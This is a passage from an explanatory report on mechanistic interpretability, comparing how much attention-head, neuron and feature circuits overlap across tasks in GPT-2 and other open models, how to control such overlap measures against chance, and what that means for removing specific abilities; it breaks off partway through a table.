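For the name task, the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer were mostly mover heads, in layers 14 to 19. At the last word of the prompt, a mover head attends to the names and raises the score of whichever one it attends to. The head that affected the answer most was a negative mover head, which attends to the second "Robert" and lowers the score of "Robert" instead.

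The team patched into the mover heads' queries and found three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, which steer the mover heads away from "Robert". They then patched into the inhibition heads' values and found induction heads and duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "Robert" back to the first mention or the word after it. In forward order, the circuit detects the repeated name, suppresses it, and copies the remaining name.

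The same procedure on the colour task again led first to mover heads, mostly the same ones. Head 15.14 (layer 15, head 14) accounted for 28% of the right colour's lead and head 16.15 for 13%, and both are mover heads in the name circuit. But patching into their queries led to content-gatherer heads instead of inhibition heads. These heads, in layers 11 and 12, attend to "pencil" and "color" in the question and carry information about which object the question is about to the end of the prompt. When the team blocked their attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing among three colours. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

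Patching into the content-gatherer heads' values traced their input back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, which connect "pencil" in the question to "pencil" in the list. Both circuits therefore detect a repeated word and use it to decide what to copy. The repetition marks the word to avoid in the name task and the location of the answer in the colour task.

To compare the circuits, the team kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage. The two circuits shared 25 heads. The name circuit also had the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and the colour circuit also had three content-gatherer heads, for a total of 32. The 78% figure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both circuits divided by the number in either, or 25/32.

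The 78% figure depends on the 2% cutoff, and the team acknowledged that researchers have no settled rule for deciding which heads belong to a circuit. A head also counts as shared even if its importance differs a lot between tasks. Head 18.5, for example, matters much more for names than for colours. The figure also means little without knowing how much two unrelated circuits would share.

### Repairing the colour circuit

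The inhibition heads are active on colour questions too, but they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the solved example, so they suppress the right colour along with the wrong ones. Patching in a different output from these heads improved the right colour's lead by 1% to 3%. The negative mover head spent most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and usually less than 5% on the colours.

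Merullo and colleagues then forced these four heads to behave as they do in the name task. On the pencil question, they made each head split its attention evenly between "black" and "yellow". Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because the experimenters had to know the wrong answers to point the heads at them. The negative mover head lowers the score of any word it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was almost certain to help. The inhibition heads provide a better test, because their direct effect on the output is too small to explain the improvement. Most of their effect must go through other heads, which in the name circuit are the mover heads. If the connection works the same way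 for colours, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours and raise the score of the right one more.

After the team altered some of the model's heads, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their direct contribution to the right answer's lead roughly tripled. The team measured attention to the wrong colours and this contribution on the 496 questions that the model had already answered correctly, so newly corrected answers don't inflate the comparison. Among the heads that the team had not altered, those with the largest original effect on the answer tended to gain the most (a rank correlation of 0.69).

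The repair experiment is stronger evidence than the 78% overlap, which could reflect a shared computation, a shared location or general upkeep. The experiment tested a prediction about which heads would change and in which direction, and that prediction could easily have failed. If the inhibition heads did something unrelated on colour prompts, there would be no particular reason to expect the mover heads to attend less to "black" when the inhibition heads were pointed at it.

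The experiment shows that the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads *can* work for colours, but the unmodified model doesn't use it that way. The team suspects that the content-gatherer heads act too late in the network for the inhibition heads to use their output. This matters for removing abilities because ablating the inhibition heads should damage the name task and leave the colour task about as good as before, while ablating the mover heads should damage both.

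### Tasks and models with less in common

A high overlap would mean little if every pair of tasks had one, so Merullo and colleagues also examined a task called greater-than. The prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two digits above 32 make a valid ending. An earlier study had found that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small depends heavily on MLP blocks, which do the numerical comparison. Merullo and colleagues saw essentially no overlap between this circuit and the name circuit.

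They then traced greater-than in GPT-2 Medium and found 18 components. Three of these also belonged to the name circuit, and four to the colour circuit. The three in both are induction heads, which attend from the second "17" to the digits that followed the first. The fourth, shared only with the colour circuit, is a mover head. The paper reports these overlaps as 16.7% and 22.2%, dividing by the 18 components of the greater-than circuit alone. Calculated in the same way as the 78%, they would be roughly 7% and 10%.

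A fourth task used prompts such as "The capital of France is". The answer isn't in the prompt, and early MLP blocks do much of the computation. Even so, four of the seven late heads that produced the answer were also mover heads in both the name and colour circuits. Over the whole circuit, 4 of 16 components were shared. These tasks mostly share the last step, in which a head attends to a position and moves information from there to the output.

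The overlap was weaker in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the top heads in GPT-2 XL were still mover heads, and some of those important for names also acted as mover heads on colours, though they were not among the most important there. A larger network has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks may use different heads for the same operation. That could make removal easier for a developer, since ablating the heads one task uses may spare the other, but it could also leave more heads that can restore the removed ability. The check covered only the final stage of each circuit, and the team called it preliminary.

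### Sequences and string edits

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) chose tasks that are more alike. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, they compared how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of digits ("1 2 3"), number words ("one two three") and months. They put the sequences in short statements about things like people's birth months, so the model also had to pick out the relevant words. To find each circuit, they ablated one component at a time and discarded it if performance stayed above 80% of the original.

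Several heads appeared in all three circuits. Head 4.4 attends between neighbouring members of a sequence only when they are in the right order. Head 7.11 carries this information to the end of the prompt, where head 9.1 attends to the latest member and raises the score of the next one. Most of the step from "March" to "April" seems to happen in the MLP block of layer 9. Before that block, the model's top prediction is usually wrong, and ablating the block reduced performance by more than 90% on every task.

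Removing head 9.1 from the circuits reduced the right answer's lead by 35% for digits, 28% for number words and 43% for months. But Lan and colleagues measured this after ablating everything outside each circuit, so no backup head could compensate. The reduction could be smaller in the intact model.

They found similar heads in Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, and also tested arithmetic there. Ablating the heads from one of the sequence circuits broke 98% to 100% of two-digit additions and 92% to 96% of subtractions, depending on the circuit. Random ablations broke 33% of additions and 20% of subtractions. With the circuit heads ablated, the model also failed almost every time on sequences with steps of 2, 3, 10 or 100. This suggests that counting and arithmetic share heads, but all of these tests involve numbers or sequences. Without a test on an unrelated task, such as naming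 capitals, we can't tell whether the ablations damaged a number mechanism or the model in general.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, had more control over the tasks because they trained the model themselves. Their network has 58 million parameters and performs ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string, reversing it, or echoing it (copying it and then repeating the last symbol). For each operation, they trained a mask that switches individual activations on or off, aiming to keep the model's output unchanged while leaving few activations on. To check the method, they ran it on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, whose circuits they knew exactly, and it recovered every neuron.

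They then ran each operation's circuit on the other operations. The circuits for echoing a string, repeating it and swapping its first and last symbols were also good at copying strings. Some of that success could be trivial, because a copied string and an echoed string differ only at the end, so the team also scored the circuits only at positions where the two correct answers differ. Related circuits shared many activations, and combining circuits produced new ones that could perform operations that the originals could not. These results show that a transformer can reuse circuits in a modular way, but the network learned only these operations, which were designed to be combined, and circuits in general language models may be less modular.

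### Changing the wording of a task

Reuse across tasks is harder to interpret if a circuit changes when the prompt changes. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on the name task in GPT-2 Small. In the standard prompt, John and Mary go to a store and John then gives someone a drink. The team inserted "Mary was happy" between the two events. Both names now occur twice, so a circuit that suppresses repeated names and copies the remaining one should fail. A second variant mentioned Mary three times.

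The full model still favoured "Mary", but by less. The circuit did better than the full model. The table shows the average lead of the right name over the wrong one, in logits.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how researchers evaluate circuits. To run a circuit by itself, researchers replace every connection outside it with an average value. In the name circuit, only the second mention of the giver, "John", has an intact route to the duplicate-token heads. The heads therefore detect when "John" is repeated but never when "Mary" is, and the circuit suppresses "John" every time. The team calls this artefact S2 Hacking, after the label S2 for the giver's second mention. In the full model, one of the inhibition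 heads splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the components of the original circuit, plus some extra connections from the added words. The new circuits shared 92% of their connections with the original for the first variant and 85% for the second. The same heads served all three wordings, even though the published account of what those heads compute could not explain the model's answers. Finding the same components in each circuit therefore doesn't mean that researchers understand the shared computation.

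A circuit is less likely to carry over between prompts when their wording differs more. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, prompts containing 200 copies of the symbols B and C in varying proportions. The prompts then asked for one of two answer words, such as "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. The team measured how much the balance between the two words shifted as the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and searched for small sets of attention heads that caused the shift.

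The researchers then kept each set of heads fixed and changed the conditions. Ablating these heads still removed 64% to 93% of the shift when the wording of the final cue changed. With "yes" and "no" as the answers, the fixed sets removed 77%, nearly as much as sets newly chosen for those words (81%). With "cat" and "dog", they removed 38%, compared with 64% for new sets. In a scan of 1,024 combinations of answer words and symbol orderings, only 6% met the researchers' thresholds for strong reuse.

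The more demanding test used ordinary English. The model read 16 short reports, such as that an item was open or was not closed, and had to say whether more of them supported one state than the other. It answered correctly 77.2% of the time. Ablating eight heads chosen using only symbolic prompts with "yes" or "no" answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating eight heads chosen on the English prompts lowered it by 15.2 points, and ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. About half of the effect carried over from symbols to English. But the symbolic and English tasks both had "yes" or "no" answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shared heads weigh the evidence or only help produce the answer.

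In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. They used attribution patching to find the top 1% of MLP neurons for each format, then measured how much each language's neurons overlapped with those for digits. The Jaccard overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and the languages ranked in this order in every model.

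Models whose neurons for digit sums and English sums overlapped more also solved more of the English sums (correlation 0.75 across 13 models). The relation was weaker for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian. Within a model, the model almost always got a sum wrong when the sum barely engaged the digit neurons, and strong engagement made a right answer more likely but didn't guarantee it. These overlaps are far below the 100% that Nainani and colleagues found, partly because neurons are much smaller units than attention heads, and partly because writing a sum in words changes nearly every token.

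### Changing the model

All the circuits for the name task above come from the GPT-2 family. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, asked whether the same kinds of head matter in three other open models with about 1 billion active parameters. Two of them, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, are standard transformers. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 8 of 64 alternative sub-networks in a layer. Xu tested them on indirect object identification, greater-than, continuing a sequence, and a binding task that required recalling which of two people lives in which city.

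Instead of using path patching, Xu picked heads for each task by their attention patterns, such as attending from the last word to the right name, and ablated them as a group. He compared most of the results with those from ten randomly chosen sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the type of head whose removal reduced accuracy most, with the change in percentage points. "Task-specific" heads are those with the attention pattern that the task seems to require.

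| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | previous-token (−82) | inhibition (−32) | mover (−18) |
| Greater-than | task-specific (−69) | none (task-specific: −1) | previous-token (−6) |
| Sequences | task-specific (−38) | task-specific (−81) | previous-token (−58) |
| Binding | induction or self-attending heads (−16) | previous-token (−32) | previous-token (−38) |

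All three models nearly always scored the right name above the wrong one, but a different type of head mattered most in each. In Pythia, several heads attend to the right name, as mover heads should, but ablating them raised accuracy by 7 points. A researcher looking only at attention patterns would have identified the wrong circuit.

Some of the entries are less reliable than they look. For sequences in OLMo, ablating random heads from the same layer caused an average drop of 57.5 points, so most of the 81-point drop isn't specific to the chosen heads. Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations have the same leading type of head with a similar effect, but the binding results for OLMo and OLMoE are nearly a counterexample. He reports that GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the clear lead for the right name that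 Nainani and colleagues measured in the same model. With only one trained copy of each model, the differences between models could come from the architecture, the training data or chance.

In these results, the previous-token heads come closest to being a shared part, but their role changes with the model. In OLMoE, ablating eight of them hurt performance on the sequence and binding tasks and, slightly, on greater-than, but raised accuracy on the name task by 26 points. In Pythia, ablating heads of the same type lowered accuracy on the name task by 82 points and did not lower it on greater-than. Developers therefore can't assume that the abilities that depend on a shared part in one model also depend on it in another.

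## Measuring overlap against a fair control

The name and colour circuits in GPT-2 Medium share 78% of their attention heads, but it's hard to tell whether that is a lot without knowing how much two unrelated circuits would share. Two circuits may overlap by chance. They may also overlap because every task needs the same basic processing, or because the tracing method tends to select the same parts whatever the task. A fair control estimates how much overlap these causes would produce if the tasks had no subskill in common.

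### Overlap by chance

In symbols, the Jaccard overlap of two circuits A and B is:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with nothing in common score 0.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 16 attention heads, or 384 heads. The name circuit has 29 of them and the colour circuit has 28. If someone picked the 28 colour heads at random, each would have a 29/384 chance of also being in the name circuit, so the expected number of shared heads is:

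29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1

The circuits share 25 heads, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. If the heads were drawn at random, the overlap would be about 0.04, and the circuits would almost never share more than seven heads.

This control is easy to exceed because no tracing method picks heads at random. Mover heads, for example, sit in layers 14 to 19, so two circuits with many mover heads will be concentrated in the same layers. A layer-matched control therefore draws as many heads from each layer as the real circuit has there. If two circuits each have five heads in a layer of 16, they would share 5 × 5 / 16 ≈ 1.6 heads there by chance. Even in the extreme case where both circuits lie within the same eight layers, which have 128 heads, the expected overlap would be 29 × 28 / 128 ≈ 6.3, far below the observed 25.

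Layer matching makes a bigger difference in ablation tests. In OLMo 1B, ablating random heads from the same layer caused most of the damage that ablating Xu's sequence heads did. Drawing control heads from the whole network would probably have made the sequence heads look far more special than they are.

Neither control can account for a head that scores highly on every task. Random sets will rarely contain it, so any two real circuits will overlap more than random ones do, even if the head is only an attention sink. A fairer control is to trace an unrelated task with the same method and measure how much its circuit shares with the others. Merullo and colleagues used a greater-than task in this way. Its circuit shared only three or four components with each of the names and colours circuits, where chance would give about one, while those two circuits shared 25 heads with each other. But the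 control was a little weak, because the greater-than circuit relies on MLP blocks and so had little opportunity to overlap with two circuits that consist almost entirely of heads.

### The specificity gap

Counting shared parts doesn't show how much each part matters. Cross-task ablation measures this directly, by ablating the circuit for one task and testing the model on another. Li and Subramani define the accuracy that task A loses when they ablate task B's circuit as:

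Δ(A, B) = accuracy on A, intact − accuracy on A, with B's circuit ablated

The specificity gap for task A is the damage from its own circuit minus the average damage from the circuits of the other n − 1 tasks:

gap(A) = Δ(A, A) − 1/(n − 1) · Σ Δ(A, B), summed over all B other than A

Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points. If ablating the circuits for five other tasks, one at a time, also lowers it by 80 points on average, the gap is zero. The addition circuit matters for addition, but no more than the other circuits do on average. If ablating the other circuits lowered it by only 20 points on average, the gap would be 60 points.

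A large gap is good evidence that a circuit contains something its own task especially needs. A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because shared computation, shared location and upkeep could all cause it. The gap will also be near zero whenever the ablations wipe out every ability.

### Circuits of heads and MLP blocks

Li and Subramani measured the gap in five models: the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and easy and hard science exam questions. They built each circuit in three steps:

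1. Score every part of the model on each of 1,000 examples.
2. Keep the top 10% of parts for each example.
3. Put a part in the task's circuit if it made the top 10% in at least half of the examples.

They did this for components and again for single MLP neurons. To see whether the same parts recur from one example to the next, they calculated the share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

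reuse = average over examples i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Here S is the task's circuit and Cᵢ is the circuit for example i. If 21 of the 24 components in an example's circuit are also in the task's circuit, the example's reuse is 21/24, or 87.5%.

They also checked whether the circuits matter by comparing each one with a random set of parts from outside the circuit, with the same size and the same mix of heads and blocks. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of the random set, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. The table shows the results for the two scoring methods, relevance patching and attribution patching with gradients averaged over five points. Reuse is the median over models and tasks, and the other figures are averages.

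| Measure | Method | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Averaged gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | Averaged gradients | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Specificity gap (points) | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 26.8 |
| Necessity | Averaged gradients | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Necessity | Relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Component circuits recur across examples but are not specific to their task, while neuron circuits are specific to their task but hardly recur across examples. Mean ablation gave the same pattern, and with averaged gradients the gaps were 1.6 points for components and 36.1 points for neurons.

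The circuits that lack specificity also overlap heavily. Under averaged gradients, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. In Gemma 2, the circuits for true-or-false logic and the name task were identical, although it's hard to think of a subskill the tasks share beyond reading English.

Most of the overlap in the Gemma 2 2B models would be expected by chance, because the method favors MLP blocks and each model has only 26 of them. With averaged gradients, a circuit contains about 22 of these blocks and very few heads. Two random sets of 22 blocks would share 22 × 22 / 26 ≈ 18.6 blocks on average, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.73. The observed averages were 0.83 for the base model and 0.88 for the chat version.

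The same preference weakens the random control. If a circuit takes 22 of 26 blocks, only four remain outside it, so no control set can have the same mix of heads and blocks. The necessity figures for these circuits, 0.47 for the base model and 0.63 for the chat version, are therefore probably too high. Relevance patching chose between 4 and 13 blocks for each circuit in the two Gemma models, which leaves enough for a properly matched control. Necessity for those circuits was only 0.11 and 0.08. They may matter less, but the imperfect control for the other circuits could account for part of the difference.

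Ablating most of a model's MLP blocks is also so drastic that it can erase a specificity gap. Li and Subramani partly address this with a finer test. For each pair of tasks, they took only the components that appeared in every example's circuit and split them into a shared core and the components exclusive to each task. They then ablated each set separately. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task damaged the other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

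Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive components cut the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. When the team kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was also specific to addition in most models. Some of the components for arithmetic therefore seem to be separate even at this coarse scale, which would make addition one of the easier abilities to remove without damaging the rest.

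### The core that all six circuits share

The 17 components shared by all six of Llama-3.2-3B's circuits are harder to explain as an effect of the method. Each circuit contains between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. If the same number of blocks had been picked at random for each circuit, about three would be in all six, but 14 are. Random selection would also put almost no attention heads in all six circuits, but three are in all of them.

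One of the three heads is the attention sink, and another attends to the words that matter in each prompt. The third splits its attention between the start-of-text marker (42%) and the body of the prompt (39%). On multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads. So chance doesn't explain the shared core, though general upkeep still might.

### Neurons and sparse features

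The neuron circuits are hard to compare because they differ so much in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for hard science questions has about 170 neurons and the one for colour questions has nearly 6,900. Ablating a larger circuit would do more damage even if neither circuit were specific to its task. But the science circuit is the smallest of the six, and ablating it still reduced accuracy on science questions more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did on average. Size therefore can't explain the whole gap.

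The name task was an exception here too. Ablating its neuron circuit didn't change accuracy on the task, which isn't surprising because attention heads perform most of the task and the neuron circuits don't include them.

Neurons may be the wrong unit if features lie in superposition, so Li and Subramani repeated the work on Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. Researchers usually treat each direction as a feature. The dictionaries had about 16,000 directions for each of the model's 26 layers.

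Feature circuits were much like neuron circuits. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Feature circuits were also much smaller, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. A dictionary four times as large did not raise reuse on any of the three tasks the team tried.

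These dictionaries left 6% of the variance in the activations unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. The team kept the unexplained part in place during every ablation, so the ablations could not remove anything the model stores there for a task. The result applies to one model and one set of dictionaries, and better dictionaries could change it.

The feature experiment also helps explain why fine-grained circuits recur so little. The name task's circuit had 256 features, and ablating them all left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of features for each sentence instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. A drop of 12 nats makes the name about 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the features common to most sentences represent the template, while the features that pick out the name vary with the sentence. Low reuse therefore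 doesn't necessarily mean that the tracing is noisy. A model may use different features for "Matthew" and "Robert" while doing the same thing with both, and removing the ability would then require finding all of those features.

### Universal, family and task-specific parts

Six tasks are too few to show whether sharing increases with task similarity. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 12 tasks to sort 168 parts of GPT-2 Small into universal, family-shared and task-specific ones. The parts were the 144 attention heads and two weight matrices from each of the 12 MLP blocks. The next section covers a survey of 46 tasks.

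Their method needs no contrast sentences. For each task they wrote 100 prompts with five paraphrases each, and calculated how the model's loss would change with each of its weights. They averaged these gradients over the paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording, then found the few directions that account for 95% of what remains. Each part then has a small set of directions for each task, called a subspace. If U and V are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning a part's subspaces for two tasks, with p and q dimensions, the overlap is:

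overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / min(p, q)

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. For two single directions, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between them, so directions 60 degrees apart overlap by 0.25. An overlap of 1 means that one subspace contains the other. This measure is stricter than checking whether two circuits share a head, because two tasks can use one head in different directions. As a chance baseline, the team compared each overlap with those of 1,000 random pairs of subspaces of the same dimensions.

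They then weighted the overlaps by how important each part is to both tasks. A part is universal if its scores are high across all pairs of tasks, family-shared if they are high only within a group of related tasks, and task-specific if a single task dominates. Nine heads were universal, all in the first three layers. Most of the family-shared and task-specific heads were in the last five layers, including two that mainly serve the greater-than tasks.

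To test the sorting, the team restricted the residual stream to the directions that each set of parts uses, and measured the change in the right answer's lead. The nine universal heads raised the lead on all 12 tasks, by 0.86 to 4.51 logits. The two greater-than heads raised it by 0.32 and 0.40 on the two versions of that task. The heads specific to the name task raised it by 0.67 on that task. Six of the seven that the team lists are also in the circuit that earlier researchers traced by hand, which is a good check on the method because the method doesn't use that circuit.

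Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Zhang and colleagues write that the two greater-than heads' effect on the other ten tasks was within one standard deviation of that of random sets. But in their table, the same heads lower the lead on the name task by 0.50, which is more than five standard deviations from random and larger than their effect on greater-than. They describe the random sets as matched for size, which may be too easy a control for the universal heads. Every later layer receives the output of the first three, so any nine early heads might affect all 12 tasks.

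The number of universal parts also depends on a cutoff. A part can be universal only if its score is in the top 10% of the 168, so about 17 parts will pass that test in any model, however modular it is. The team kept only the labels that stayed the same under four versions of the procedure. The result ranks parts by how widely they are shared, but doesn't measure how much of GPT-2 Small is shared overall.

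The name and colour tasks did not form a family in this study, but that does not necessarily contradict Merullo and colleagues, who used GPT-2 Medium rather than GPT-2 Small. The colour task also had the noisiest data. Its gradients differed almost as much between paraphrases of one prompt as between different prompts, with a ratio of 0.81, while the other 11 tasks had ratios between 0.13 and 0.57. The two tasks may also use the same heads in different directions, which a count of shared heads would miss.

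### Separate directions in shared neurons

Two abilities can share every neuron and still be separable. Suppose that one ability depends on a quantity a and another on a quantity b, and that a network has two neurons:

neuron 1 = a + b
neuron 2 = a − b

Suppose one ability depends on a quantity a, another depends on b, and two neurons have activations a + b and a − b. Ablating either neuron damages both abilities. But the sum of the activations is 2a and their difference is 2b, so removing the sum direction deletes a and leaves b untouched. The two abilities therefore overlap completely when measured by neurons and not at all when measured by directions.

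Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that many networks are organised like this. They distinguish three kinds of modularity. In unit-level modularity, two functions use separate neurons. In orthogonal modularity, the functions become separate after a rotation of the activation space, as in the example above. In linear modularity, they become separate after a more general invertible transformation, which may stretch or skew the space within limits. Their test is double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience: ablating the components for either function should harm only that function.

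The clearest results come from small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, trained on 11 cognitive tasks. The team chose two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. For each kind of modularity, they calculated an index of how cleanly the ablations separate the tasks. In networks with tanh neurons, a common type, the index was 0.00 for neurons grouped by how strongly each task drives them, 0.08 for the best grouping a search could find, 0.37 after a rotation, and 0.47 after a general transformation. In networks with softplus neurons, it was between 0.59 and 0.73 for every kind of modularity.

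Analysing only the neurons would therefore have missed real separation in the tanh networks. The experiment was a favourable case, though, because the tasks had nothing in common. Saha and colleagues also learned each transformation using data from the two tasks they wanted to separate, so a developer would need to know in advance which abilities to keep.

The evidence for language models is less direct. The paper's abstract describes ablations in language models too, but the methods section describes a retrieval test. The team learned one subspace for syntax and one for meaning. They then checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in the meaning subspace were paraphrases of it, and whether its nearest neighbours in the syntax subspace shared its grammatical template. Success would show that the two kinds of information can be separated, which is weaker than showing that the model can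 lose one and keep using the other.

The argument is consistent with Li and Subramani's disappointing result for sparse features, which are also directions. A sparse autoencoder learns directions that reconstruct the activations well, and its training doesn't favour directions that separate two particular tasks.

### Four ways an overlap figure misleads

An overlap figure can mislead because of its threshold, the size of the units, the tracing method, or the lack of a control.

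The threshold can change the conclusion. With relevance patching, Li and Subramani's component circuits had an average overlap of about 0.38 when a component had to appear in half of a task's examples to be included, but nearly zero when it had to appear in all of them. With averaged gradients, the overlap was much steadier, between 0.36 and 0.80 for all but the smallest circuits. The specificity gap for neurons also fell, from 29.4 points to 18.1, when the team kept the top 30% of neurons per example instead of the top 10%.

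Unit size affects measured overlap because large units hold more unrelated things. The easy and hard science questions come from the same exam collection and probably need nearly the same abilities. Their component circuits overlapped by 0.76 to 0.96, while their neuron circuits overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. Both ranges describe the same two tasks in the same models, so neither can be the single correct measure of how much the tasks share.

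The tracing method can affect circuit overlap more than the task does. For the same task and model, the component circuits found by Li and Subramani's two scoring methods had an average overlap of only 0.23, and the neuron circuits had an overlap of 0.16. Circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, when both were traced with averaged gradients.

Some disagreement between methods is legitimate, because they can answer different questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared activation patching with a method that swaps weights. They took a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, gave both the same prompt, and copied the weights of one part from the trained model into the base model. To judge the effect, they found a direction in the activations that represents an instruction, such as "write in capital letters", and measured how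 closely the model's activations line up with it:

effect = (F(base with one part copied) − F(base)) / (F(trained) − F(base))

F is the cosine similarity between the activations and the instruction's direction. An effect of 1 means that copying this part alone restores everything the trained model adds.

On the capital-letters task, weight patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers, while activation patching picked out attention heads in middle layers, and the two lists overlapped little. Ablating the heads badly damaged performance on the task, but putting their contributions back into the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons store what training added, and that the heads collect it and pass it on. If so, a developer who edits weights should target the neurons, even though activation patching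 would pick out the heads.

They also compared six instructions in Llama-3.2-3B, including "use no commas" and "add a title", and found limited overlap among the top heads and neurons. Copying the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually helped that instruction more than the others. Although these tasks are all forms of instruction following, their parts seem to overlap less than those of Li and Subramani's unrelated tasks, which is another sign that measured overlap depends heavily on the method and the units compared.

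Without a control, low overlap figures can mislead as well as high ones. Llama-3.2-3B has 229,376 neurons, so two random sets of 2,000 would share about 17. An overlap of 200 would look small but be more than ten times chance. De Varda and colleagues found an overlap of 0.069 between sums in Italian words and sums in digits. Two random choices of 1% of a model's neurons overlap by only about 0.005, so their figure is roughly 14 times chance.

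Even an overlap well above chance may leave two abilities largely separable. In Gemma 2 2B, the neuron circuit for addition shares an average of 25 neurons with another task's circuit, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Yet ablating another task's circuit reduced the model's accuracy on addition by less than a third, while ablating addition's own circuit reduced it to zero.

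## Mapping which abilities share neurons

Comparisons of six or twelve tasks are too small to show which kinds of ability tend to share neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 tasks in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. If abilities fall into groups that share neurons mostly within the group, most of the unintended damage from removing one ability should be to others in its group.

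### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Brain-imaging studies suggest that people use largely separate brain networks for four domains: language; maths, logic and code; reasoning about other people; and reasoning about physical objects. Han and colleagues sorted their tasks into these domains and asked whether language models divide the work in a similar way. The eight language tasks include choosing "are" after "The keys on the table". The 20 tasks in maths, logic and code include sums, syllogisms and predicting what a short program prints. The nine social tasks include saying how Ali feels after winning a competition, and the nine physical tasks include judging whether an object floats or sinks.

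Each task consists of pairs of prompts that look alike but have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The team used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last prompt token, summed the scores over the pairs the model answered correctly, and kept the top 0.1% for each task. That gave 1,311 neurons per task in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

Two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. With 1,311 neurons per task, that is about 300 shared neurons within a domain and about 76 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share one or two, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. Clustering the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels, produced four groups that closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted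 Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance level).

The researchers then ablated each task's neurons and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. This gap was statistically significant in all six models. Averaging each model's separate results gives 23.5 and 2.7 points. The table gives the results by domain, with overlaps in per cent and accuracy losses in percentage points.

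| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss on this domain from ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
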